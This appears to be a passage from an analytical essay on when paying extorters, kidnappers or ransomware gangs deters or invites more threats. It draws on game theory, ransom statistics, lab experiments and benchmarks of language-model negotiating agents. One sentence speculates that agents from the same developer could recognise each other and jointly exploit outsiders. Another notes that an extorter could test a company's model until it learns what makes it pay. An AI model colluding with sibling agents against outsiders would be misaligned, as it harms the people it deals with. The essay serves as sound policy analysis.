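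If everyone copies this strategy, everyone earns 0, because two extortionate players who meet each return help only 60% of the time and the help dies out. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that extortionate players and unconditional helpers can coexist. With the numbers above, a third of the population would be extortionate and everyone would earn 1.6 instead of 2. Slightly more than half of that loss arises when extortionate players meet each other, much as it does with hawks.

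That mixture doesn't last if other strategies are available. Tit-for-tat, which copies the counterpart's last move, can invade it, and so can win-stay lose-shift, which helps whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortionate strategies were never the most common. They helped cooperation by replacing players who never help, after which win-stay lose-shift took over. When new players could use any strategy with a one-round memory, evolution favoured extortionate ones only in very small populations, of up to about 10 players. In such a small group, a player can benefit from hurting a rival even if it also hurts itself, because success depends on doing better than the others.

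Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, who had asked whether extortionate strategies could survive in an evolving population, drew attention to the opposite kind, generous strategies. A generous player takes the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation instead of the larger share of the gains. In the comparisons that Hilbe and colleagues describe, generous players do as well as win-stay lose-shift. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, using different payoffs, also found that extortionate strategies do not prevail in large populations. They discuss an exception in which players carry a tag and extort only those who don't share it. This could matter for AI agents, because agents from the same developer that recognised each other could exploit outsiders without extorting one another.

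Exploiters also avoid each other when they belong to a separate population, as sellers do when they deal only with buyers. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, and let the symbionts evolve faster. The symbionts gained from adapting quickly at first, but in the long run the hosts became extortionate and the symbionts learned to cooperate because that was their best reply. The hosts took more than 90% of the surplus on average. When both sides evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. The hosts had to adapt slowly to succeed, because the best response to a partner who always helps is to stop helping altogether, which would have destroyed the cooperation they depended on. A company that retrains its purchasing agent every week to do best against an unchanging sales agent may be putting itself in the symbionts' position.

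People can also end up rewarding exploiters. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired human subjects with computer players. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Subjects may find it pointless to punish a machine. If so, people who negotiate directly with AI agents could be vulnerable to extortion.

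### Bargaining over hostages

A kidnapping victim's family usually faces the kidnapper only once, so it has little reason to think about later cases. The game theorist Reinhard Selten worked out the consequences in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends his model.

The kidnapper demands a ransom D and the family offers C, which may be less. The kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage, but Selten assumes that he may do it anyway out of anger, with probability a(1 − C/D). This is 0 if the family offers the full amount and a if it offers nothing. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and if they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

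Suppose that losing the hostage would be as bad for the family as losing 1,000, that a is 25% and that q is 20%. If the kidnapper demands 250, the family could offer 249. That would save it 0.8 on average, since it has a one in five chance of recovering the ransom. It would also raise the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. A death would cost the family 1,000 but save it the expected payment of 200, so the extra risk costs 0.8 as well. At 250 the family is therefore just willing to pay in full, and if he asked for more, it would offer less. In general, the kidnapper does best by demanding

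D = aW/((1 + a)(1 − q)),

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies.

The kidnapper expects to keep 200, minus his expected loss from being caught by the police. If a family could commit in advance to offering nothing, he would expect a loss and leave it alone. But once he has the hostage, paying is the family's best choice, and he knows that. The ransom also depends on the family's fear that he might act against his own interest. If a were 5% instead of 25%, his best demand would be about 60, so he has good reason to seem dangerous.

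In this model, better policing raises the best ransom demand but still makes kidnapping less attractive. If q rises from 20% to 50%, the best demand rises from 250 to 400, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so will pay more. The kidnapper's average takings stay at 200, but he is more likely to go to prison. Iqbal and colleagues add that release may no longer be the kidnapper's best choice if the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who release their hostages than those who kill them.

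A government deals with many hostage-takers, so it has a much stronger reason than a family to refuse. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, and terrorists then decide whether to try to take hostages. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that the usual case for a refusal policy needs four conditions:

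- The terrorists believe the government's pledge.
- The government knows in advance what refusing would cost it.
- The terrorists gain only if the government gives in.
- Security spending is high enough to stop them from taking hostages successfully.

Sandler and Arce doubt that any of the four conditions holds in practice. The pledge is the most obvious weakness, since a government may keep it when the hostages are of little political importance but regret it when terrorists seize someone whose death it can't accept. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its stated policy, and Israel, which also had a policy of refusal, was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren taken at Maalot in 1974. Economists call such a policy time inconsistent, because the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice when the time comes. A government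 could make its pledge more believable by penalizing itself for concessions, for example through a constitutional amendment. Otherwise, terrorists may just learn to choose more valuable hostages.

Concessions also affect which opponents are left. Sandler and Arce consider a terrorist group made up of moderates, who would settle for a small concession, and hardliners, who prefer violence to accepting it. A government that doesn't know how many of each there are may offer the small concession. The moderates accept it, and the hardliners keep fighting without them. A larger concession would satisfy both, but it would give the moderates a reason to pretend to be hardliners.

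### How one victim's payment endangers others

In an earlier model by Sandler and two colleagues, terrorists use governments' past concessions to estimate what they can get. Each concession therefore affects everyone who might be targeted next, but the government making it ignores that effect. Governments do something similar when they let a terrorist group operate from their territory as long as it does no damage there. Sandler and Arce describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does best for itself by making such an arrangement but undermines other governments' efforts against the group.

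The online-shop example shows how hard this trap can be to escape. Suppose an extorter can threaten any of 100 companies once a year, always attacks after a refusal, and can't tell beforehand who will refuse.

| Companies that refuse | Extorter's expected profit per threat | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 30 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 65 |
| 79% | 0.35 | 85.3 |
| 81% | −0.35, so she makes no threats | 0 |

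The companies lose 30 each if they all pay and nothing if they all refuse. Between these extremes, the average loss rises with each refusal until the threats stop. A company that is among the first to refuse loses 100 instead of 30 and protects nobody. If a campaign persuades half of the companies to refuse, the average loss more than doubles. The threats stop only when more than 80% refuse, and then the companies that would still pay are safe too.

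The sudden change at 80% comes from assuming that all extorters have the same costs. If their costs differ, so that threats fall in proportion to the number of companies that pay, the companies' average loss still rises at first as more of them refuse, and it drops below 30 only when more than 57% refuse. If we also count the extorters' gains in full, more than 98% have to refuse before the total is higher than when everyone pays.

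*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats between powerful agents, argues that most agents have an interest in measures that make extortion harder, since extortion lowers total value and few agents can be sure they will always be the ones making threats. But everyone would like somebody else to bear the burden of these measures. A law or an industry agreement could solve the problem if it got enough companies to stop paying extortionists at the same time.

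### When refusing deters nobody

If exploiters can't observe an agent's policy, a refusal won't change what they do next. The attempt ratio is then 1, and the company should pay whenever the demand is smaller than the expected harm. But an AI agent's policy is hard to keep secret. An extorter may be able to buy access to the same model the company uses and test threats on it until she knows what makes it pay. A private settlement can also become public.

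Having source code that others can read doesn't guarantee that an agent's refusal to pay will work either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can inspect each other's code. The extorter might see that the victim will never pay and give up, but the victim might equally see that the extorter will certainly attack if it isn't paid, and so pay. The essay finds no obvious solution. It also describes an argument that the worse predictor has an advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and have to accept.

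The number of exploiters may also be fixed. If only one supplier can harm a company, paying it won't create a second. But the same supplier can come back next month or ask for more, and the attempt ratio is based on the number of threats, not the number of extorters. A fixed number of exploiters is therefore a good reason to pay only if the number and size of their demands are also fixed, for example because the two parties won't deal with each other again.

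Some exploiters gain even when their victims refuse to pay. A terrorist group may want publicity or martyrdom, as Sandler and Arce point out, and a rival company may want the online shop to fail. Refusing saves the money but doesn't remove their reason to attack.

Giving in to hard bargaining should be judged separately from giving in to threats, because it attracts people who have something to sell. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to a threat invites more threats, while a successful bargain invites more trade. If a buyer's agent is known for accepting 135 and this draws 10 extra sellers, the buyer gains 50 in total and the sellers gain 950. The buyer's loss comes from paying 135 to sellers who would have come anyway and accepted 90. If the agent would accept 150, however, every seller it attracts leaves the buyer 10 worse off.

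Finally, one family or small shop may be too small to affect how profitable extorters expect extortion to be, and it would be harsh to ask it to lose 100 for almost no deterrent effect. This doesn't excuse a developer whose agent handles threats for a million such shops, because the developer decides for all of them at once, and extorters will learn from the first few how the rest will respond.

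## What ransoms, ransomware and appeasement experiments show

Refusing is the better policy for the online shop when the attempt ratio is above 3.3, or above 53.5 if the extorters' gains count in full. Measuring the real ratio would require randomly assigning governments or companies to pay or refuse every demand, then counting the threats each received. Since nobody can do that, researchers have compared countries that pay ransoms with countries that don't, tracked the income of ransomware gangs, and paid volunteers to attack each other in experiments.

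### Concessions and later kidnappings

In the best-known estimate for kidnapping, Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over 1978–2013. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as random events and estimates what raises or lowers their average rate. Changepoints are dates when that rate shifts, for example because a war breaks out. The Bayesian version estimates from the data how probable each date is, so the researchers don't have to choose one themselves.

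The model covers three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which publicly refuse to make concessions; the European Union without the UK; and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). In a review for the research organisation RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won something.

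| Nationality of the hostages | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These groups differ less than their reputations suggest. Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions more often than kidnappers of people from the ten paying countries, partly because other governments gave in on America's behalf. After 2001, the paying countries still conceded in fewer than a quarter of cases. Eight of the ten belong to the European Union, so the paying-country and EU groups largely contain the same kidnappings, and comparisons using them are not independent tests of the theory.

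Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university news item, presents the 87% figure as the gap between countries that negotiated and countries that did not pay. In Jenkins's more detailed account, concessions raised the median rate of kidnapping by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008. The 87% is the increase that the United States and the UK avoided by refusing. It is an estimate of kidnappings that never happened, so its accuracy depends on the model. Todd Sandler, one of the three researchers, told Horner that a government that gives in to free one hostage can expect roughly one more kidnapping.

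Several things could produce this pattern even if concessions had little effect. Skilled kidnappers will take more hostages and also win more concessions. Al-Qaeda's affiliates took many hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until they have caught him, and in some countries criminal gangs seize whomever they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. Jenkins counts only 356 kidnapped Americans in one database between 1970 and 2016, with annual totals between one and 19, so a single busy group can change the trend. A statistical model can allow for some of this, but nobody observed what the same kidnappers would have done if France had refused to pay.

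### Who gets taken, and who comes home

A simpler test is to count hostages by nationality. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the American think tank New America, collected 1,185 cases of Westerners whom terrorists, militants or pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America saw no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

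These counts don't show how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. The United States has about five times as many people as Italy or France, and it lost less than a third as many hostages per capita as either. But Britain, which also refuses to pay, has about as many people as France and lost almost the same number of hostages, so the low American rate is weak evidence that refusing deters kidnappers. Population is also a poor substitute for the number of aid workers, journalists and engineers in dangerous places, which nobody seems to have counted. The comparison is therefore too crude to rule out an increase of the size Brandt and colleagues estimate.

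Refusing to pay is much more clearly associated with worse outcomes for people already taken hostage. Captors murdered 41 of the 225 Americans in New America's data (18%), 14 of the 137 Britons (10%) and 35 of the other 823 Westerners (4%). Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than the UK, compared with 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

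Policy is probably not the only reason. Jenkins points out that jihadists were especially hostile to the United States and wanted revenge for its wars. Britain fought in the same wars, and a West Point study that he summarises found that jihadists killed 32% of their British hostages, while other captors killed 6%. Some of the other captors only wanted cash, which families or employers could pay whatever the government's policy. But France also fought jihadists, and its citizens came home much more often.

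New America also uses a change in French policy as evidence. In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in the data came after its first failed raid under the new approach. But attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage 20% of the time. The French deaths therefore reflect the tougher policy as a whole, and we can't tell from them how many resulted from refusing to pay.

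### What kidnappers did next

In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. The guerrillas then took a Japanese consul general, and the government met their demands again. It went on to release 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Both the number of kidnappings and the number of prisoners released for each ambassador rose, which looks like a direct response to the guerrillas' success.

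Yet kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to negotiate. Guerrillas there often wanted publicity and made no demands. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the three governments' brutal destruction of the guerrilla groups, including Brazil's, which had won every negotiation.

Ransoms are common in ordinary American kidnappings, but the crime is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnapper. Catching kidnappers may therefore matter more than refusing to pay them. But Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists in individual incidents generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they explain by the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

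Refusing to pay a ransom can move the harm to someone else. Argentina's government took a hard line, so the guerrillas stopped seizing officials and began kidnapping executives, whose companies paid. Demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. One such kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, an amount that had taken Uruguay's guerrillas about 30 bank robberies to collect. Italy and Colombia later outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect on the number of kidnappings.

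### Does negotiating encourage terror?

Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, looked for a general pattern in 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges across 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. About a third of these incidents led to negotiations, and in 16% the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted. For each country and year, the researchers calculated a terror index,

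E = log(1 + incidents + deaths + hostages),

and estimated how it changed with the share of incidents that led to negotiations. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, for worldwide changes from year to year and for the country's terror index in the previous year. A wave of terror may itself push governments to negotiate, so they used data from earlier years to isolate the part of the negotiation rate that the current wave could not have caused.

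A 1% increase in the negotiation rate raised the index by about 0.72%, and a 1% increase in the terrorists' success rate raised it by about 0.37%. Arin and colleagues infer that unsuccessful negotiations encourage more terror than successful ones. The two percentages are weak evidence for this. Negotiation is about twice as common as success, so a 1% increase in it is a larger change, which explains most of the difference. The underlying coefficients are almost equal, at 0.98 and 1.04. A further test that included both rates at once gives better support. Success no longer had a significant effect in that test, so what matters may be whether a government negotiates at all.

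The coefficients also allow a rough comparison with the attempt ratio. Going from concessions in no incidents to concessions in all of them adds 1.04 to the index. Since the index is a logarithm, this multiplies the sum inside it by e^1.04, or about 2.8. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 6.6.

That estimate may be too low because a country has a negotiation rate only in a year with at least one incident. Of the 3,500 combinations of country and year, 603 met that condition, and the main estimates use just 240. If a firm refusal prevented every attack for a year, that year would drop out of the analysis, although it would be the best evidence for refusing.

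Arin and colleagues found no sign that terrorists who couldn't negotiate switched to bombings, or that one country's negotiations raised terror in others. More negotiation was followed by more terror in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one conflict.

### Paying an attacker in the laboratory

Experiments can help establish cause and effect because the researchers decide who is able to pay. In *Resource Transfers Reduce but Do Not Eliminate Conflict* (2024), a chapter of Reddmann's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues put 144 people into 72 pairs for 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker and the defender each had 30 units of money and chose how much to spend on fighting. Both lost whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left.

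In half of the pairs, chosen at random, the defender could first give the attacker some money. The attacker did not have to hold back in return, so a defender facing a purely selfish attacker should have given nothing. But defenders paid in about 20% of rounds, giving 8.8 units on average. The table shows averages per round, calculated from the study's regressions.

| Rounds | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker earns | Defender earns | Total earned |
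|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that could not use payments | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 25.0 |
| Pairs that could use payments | 10.7 | 12.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 37.4 |
| Of these, rounds without a payment | 10.2 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 11.1 | 37.3 |
| Of these, rounds with a payment | 10.8 | 8.1 | 35.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |

Pairs with the option to pay spent about a third less on conflict. Both sides earned more, but the attacker gained 8.6 units a round and the defender only 3.8. Attackers still won about as often as in the pairs without payments.

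When defenders did pay, they reduced their defenses, but attackers did not scale back their attacks. Attackers won 48% of those rounds, compared with 31% of the rounds without a payment. The two sides' combined payoff was 4 units higher because they wasted less on fighting, but the defender ended up almost 5 units poorer. Anyone who looked only at the combined payoff would call these payments a success and miss the defender's loss.

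The researchers assigned the option to pay at random, so it probably caused the drop in fighting. The comparison between rounds with and without a payment is weaker evidence, because defenders chose when to pay and may have done so when they already feared an attack. If so, the payments could have calmed attackers who would otherwise have spent even more. It is also unclear why fighting was so much lower in rounds without a payment, though attackers may have held back in the hope of being paid later.

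Attackers reacted to payments in opposite ways, which the average doesn't show. Of the 23 attackers who ever received a payment, 12 spent an average of 6.7 units more on attack in rounds with a payment, and 11 spent an average of 7.0 units less. Some of this split could be chance, because many attackers received only a few payments. Reddmann and colleagues also looked at how consistently each attacker reacted, and found that 11 usually attacked less after a payment, five usually attacked at least as much, and seven followed no clear pattern.

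A later experiment in the same chapter asked attackers to state in advance how much they would spend on attack for each possible payment from 0 to 30. After the researchers removed careless answers, 85 attackers remained. They spent an average of 10.6 units with no payment, 11.8 with a payment of 5, and 11.3 with a payment of 10. Only payments of 15 or more reduced attacks sharply, and these left little for the attacker to take or for the defender to spend on defense. The small payments that most defenders chose were therefore a poor way to deter the average attacker.

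The attackers also divided money between themselves and a stranger, which let the researchers measure how much they cared about others. Prosocial attackers, who gave up more for the stranger, attacked less than selfish ones at every level of payment. The gap was widest for payments of 5 to 15. Reddmann and colleagues conclude that prosocial attackers are more likely to hold back when paid. But attacks by selfish people eventually fell slightly faster as payments grew, so the regression supports a narrower claim, that prosocial people attack less in general and that small payments are especially risky with selfish ones.

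In real life an attacker can sometimes make a binding promise. In another set of laboratory conflicts, *Make Him an Offer He Can’t Refuse* found that binding payments reduced fighting, although 30% of the people offered one rejected it. Non-binding payments also reduced waste, but by less. Criminals can rarely make binding promises, however, and the stakes in all these experiments were tiny, with one unit in the Leiden study worth 20 pence.

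### Ransomware: fewer victims pay, but attacks rise

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for it. Victims have become less willing to pay. If the number of attacks depended mainly on payments, we would expect attacks to fall.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that a record low of 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The gangs' income may not have fallen, though. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million it now counts for 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports this as the second yearly fall in a row. But Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it as it identified more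 payments, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, reports that the number of attacks gangs claimed on public websites rose by 50% over the same year, to nearly 8,000. Based on the first counts for both years, income per claimed attack fell by about a third. In the first quarter of 2026, Check Point Research counted 2,122 new victims on these sites, 12% below the previous quarter's record but more than twice the 977 of early 2024 (*The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*).

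Claimed attacks are an imperfect measure because gangs publish victims' names mainly to punish or pressure those who haven't paid. When more victims refuse to pay, more names appear even if the number of attacks stays the same. Most of the 50% rise is probably real, though, because refusals alone could explain it only if the share of victims who pay had dropped from 52% to 28% in a single year.

Attacks have not fallen since payments fell, at least so far. This doesn't prove that refusing to pay fails to deter attackers, because attacking also became cheaper, and attacks might have increased more without the refusals. Poddar reports that criminals could buy access to a victim's network for $439 in 2026, down from $1,427 in 2023. Gangs may also attack more victims to make up for lower income from each. In Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Corsin Carmichael, the founder of a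 cybercrime research site, describes the gangs as "working harder for diminishing returns".

When costs are this low, the attacks may continue until almost all victims refuse to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a median payment of $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 among clients of the company, which helps victims respond to extortion. If one victim in about 340 paid that much, it would cover the cost of access to all of them. The gangs have many other expenses, including their own time, so the share of victims who must pay for the gangs to break even is higher, but it could still be far below 28%.

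The reported share of victims who pay also depends heavily on which victims are counted. Coveware's rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, and it fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026. But *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, close to its four-year average. Coveware's clients have expert help and include many victims of data theft alone, who don't need a decryption key to keep working. The decline in payments may therefore partly reflect a change in the type of attack.

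Another reason for victims of data theft to refuse is that payment may not buy what the criminals promised. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but another criminal group had samples of them and could continue the extortion. Only 15% of Coveware's clients in cases of data theft alone paid in that quarter.

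### Britain's planned ban on payments

On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that the UK government would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. Ministers hope that criminals will stop attacking these organisations if the law prevents them from paying. Medium-sized and large private companies could still pay but would have to report attacks.

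The ban is not yet law. The government consulted on it in January 2025 and confirmed that July that it would go ahead. It then went quiet, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* said the plan had lost momentum. The government now intends to put the ban in the National Security Bill. It has given no timetable and hasn't explained how it would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), citing the BBC, says that the ban will also cover extortion over stolen data and that organisations that break it will face sanctions, including fines.

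Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the consultation supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Specialists have been more doubtful. At a workshop in early 2025 held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, some participants argued that most attackers are opportunists who don't single out British victims. They also thought the UK probably accounts for less than 10% of victims worldwide, too few to damage the gangs' income much. RUSI's commentary *Ransomware* warned that the proposals could do national security more harm than good.

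A partial ban could also repeat what happened in Argentina, with criminals moving to targets that can still pay. And a hospital that can't restore its records would have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without care. A ban would at least make many victims refuse at once. The case for a ban is stronger if gangs can tell which organisations it covers and those organisations can recover without paying.

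The ban's effects will be hard to measure. If compulsory reporting starts at the same time as the ban, recorded attacks may rise even if actual attacks fall. Comparing hospitals with private companies would avoid some of that problem, but if gangs move from hospitals to companies, the comparison will make the ban look more effective than it is.

### How the estimates compare with the break-even ratios

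An increase of 64% to 87% in kidnappings corresponds to a ratio between 1.6 and 1.9, and the estimate from Arin and colleagues' coefficients is about 2.8. Both are below the online shop's threshold of 3.3 and far below 53.5, although the uncertainty around 2.8 extends well above 3.3. These numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that paying is usually best.

The attempt ratio compares always paying with never paying, but the ten countries that reportedly pay made concessions in only 23.8% of cases after 2001. If that was enough to raise kidnappings by 72%, and the effect grows in proportion, conceding every time would raise them by about 300%, which gives a ratio of about 4. The true relationship could be flatter if kidnappers run out of victims, or steeper if guaranteed payment attracts new gangs. The extrapolation is a guess about conditions nobody has observed,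 but it is enough to move the ratio from below 3.3 to above it.

The ratio also leaves out the size of the demands. If extorters learned from the online shop's willingness to pay that they could ask for 60 instead of 30, the shop should refuse once paying drew more than 1.7 times as many threats as refusing. In Brazil, demands rose from 15 prisoners to 70, which suggests that larger demands are a serious possibility.

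The threshold for total welfare falls much further if paying doesn't always prevent an attack. The figure of 53.5 holds only if an extorter who is paid never attacks. If she attacks anyway in 5% of cases, a paid threat destroys 7.25 on average instead of 2, and refusing becomes better above a ratio of about 15. If she attacks in 20% of cases, the threshold is below 5. LockBit's broken promises therefore matter even to someone who counts every unit the criminals receive as a gain.

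The harm in a kidnapping is mostly the risk of death, so the shop's thresholds don't apply. If we count only hostages' deaths, we can calculate another threshold from New America's figures. Captors murdered 18% of American hostages and 4% of Western hostages who were neither American nor British, so paying would cost more hostages' lives only if it led to more than about 4.3 times as many kidnappings. With the British figure of 10%, the threshold is 2.4. Both thresholds are probably too high, because hostility to the two countries explains some of the murders. On Brandt and colleagues' estimates, paying would still save hostages' lives overall, but that calculation leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with the ransoms.

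## What tests of language-model agents show

Tests of language-model agents are easier to interpret than records of kidnappings or ransomware because researchers set the payoffs. They know what each deal was worth to each side and what the best possible deal would have been worth, so they can calculate how much value one agent lost to the other and how much the two lost together.

Studies can be compared by setting the largest possible surplus at 100. The loss to everyone is 100 minus the two sides' combined gain. The loss to the other side is half of that combined gain minus what the worse-off side gained. A sale of the machine at 135 produces a loss of 45 to the other side and 0 to everyone, while an impasse produces a loss of 0 to the other side and 100 to everyone. Using an even split as the baseline is only a convention, but these experiments rarely give a reason to use a different one.

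### Agreements are common, good ones are rare

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 simulated negotiations over online purchases, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartment rentals. The same model played both buyer and seller. The agents bargained over price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length, without knowing how much the other side cared about each term. Changing the price only moves value from one side to the other, so the agents can raise the total value of a deal only by finding terms that one side wants more than the other minds giving.

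Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 8.2% of the tasks timed out after 20 rounds without an agreement. But the contracts the agents agreed on realised only 57% to 67% of the possible surplus on average. For every model, fewer than one agreement in ten was both close to the maximum surplus and reasonably even, although a deal at the maximum counted as reasonably even if the worse-off side got as little as 28% of the surplus.

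Liu and colleagues also report the average total gain and the average gain of the worse-off side over all 160 tasks. Both the value moved and the value destroyed can be calculated from these averages.

| Model | Total gain | Gain of the worse-off side | Lost to the other side | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54 | 14.8 | 12 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 12.6 | 9 | 57 |
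| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 11.9 | 9 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35 | 8.3 | 9 | 65 |
| InternVL3-38B | 29 | 8.5 | 6 | 71 |

The loss to everyone is between four and 12 times as large as the loss to the other side. That overstates the difference, because these averages count a contract as worth 0 if it leaves one side worse off than no deal, even when the other side gained more than that side lost. Such contracts were probably common for the weakest model. Its agreements averaged 57 but its tasks averaged only 29, and timeouts explain only about five points of that gap. Among agreed contracts alone, the loss to everyone is still 33 to 43. These agents mostly failed by missing value that neither side got. But each model bargained with itself, so the results show little about what a stronger agent could take from a weaker one.

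Agents did worse when there were more buyers or sellers. The average score on the benchmark's own scale fell from 36.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. In the larger markets, Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the best one that any buyer and seller could have made, so an agent also loses points by settling with the wrong partner. The lower score is therefore not clear evidence against the theory that competition reduces waste.

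### A score that treats harm like an impasse

The benchmark's main score combines both kinds of loss in one number. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two sides' gains as fractions of the largest possible surplus. If they agree in round t and neither ends up worse off than with no deal, the score is

0.99^(t−1) × (20 + 80 × 4r₁r₂).

The product r₁r₂ is Nash welfare, and the factor of 4 scales it so that a perfect even split scores 100. Any other outcome scores about −2.6. If the agents in the machine sale agreed in the first round, they would score as follows.

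| Outcome | Total value | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Sale at 135 | 100 | 35.2 |
| Sale at 150 | 100 | −2.6 |
| Impasse | 0 | −2.6 |

A harmful sale gets the same score as no sale, although it creates 100 more in value. A sale at 135 gets the same score as a deal that wastes 56% of the surplus and splits the rest evenly. We therefore can't tell from Gemini's leading score of 42.3 whether its typical deal was lopsided or wasteful. Penalising both is defensible in a benchmark, because most people would not want an agent that signs contracts at 150. But a developer who trains agents to raise this score would teach them to treat a harmful deal and an impasse as equally bad, and whether they are is in dispute. Benchmarks should report total value and each side's share separately, as Liu and colleagues do in their additional results.

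### Contracts worse than no deal

Harmful agreements are easier to count in a simulated supply chain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

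In the main experiment, each model bargained with itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total. The agents agreed in 98.9% of them and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. Both sides know that some trade is worthwhile at either level of demand, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply that any surplus had to be lost here. The missing 4.6% came from three sources.

| Outcome | Negotiations | Lost, as a share of all possible surplus |
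|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 24 | 1.11% |
| Agreement that left one side worse off than no deal | 138 | 0.56% |
| Other agreements, with poorly chosen terms | 1,998 | 2.89% |

The 24 impasses destroyed about twice as much value as the 138 harmful contracts. An impasse lost the whole surplus, while a harmful contract lost roughly 9% of it on average. In a harmful contract, the counterpart got the remaining surplus plus whatever the victim lost. These contracts come close to fitting the first premise, since the victims did badly but almost all the value survived. In total, the most value was lost in ordinary contracts that could have satisfied both sides but did not capture all the available surplus.

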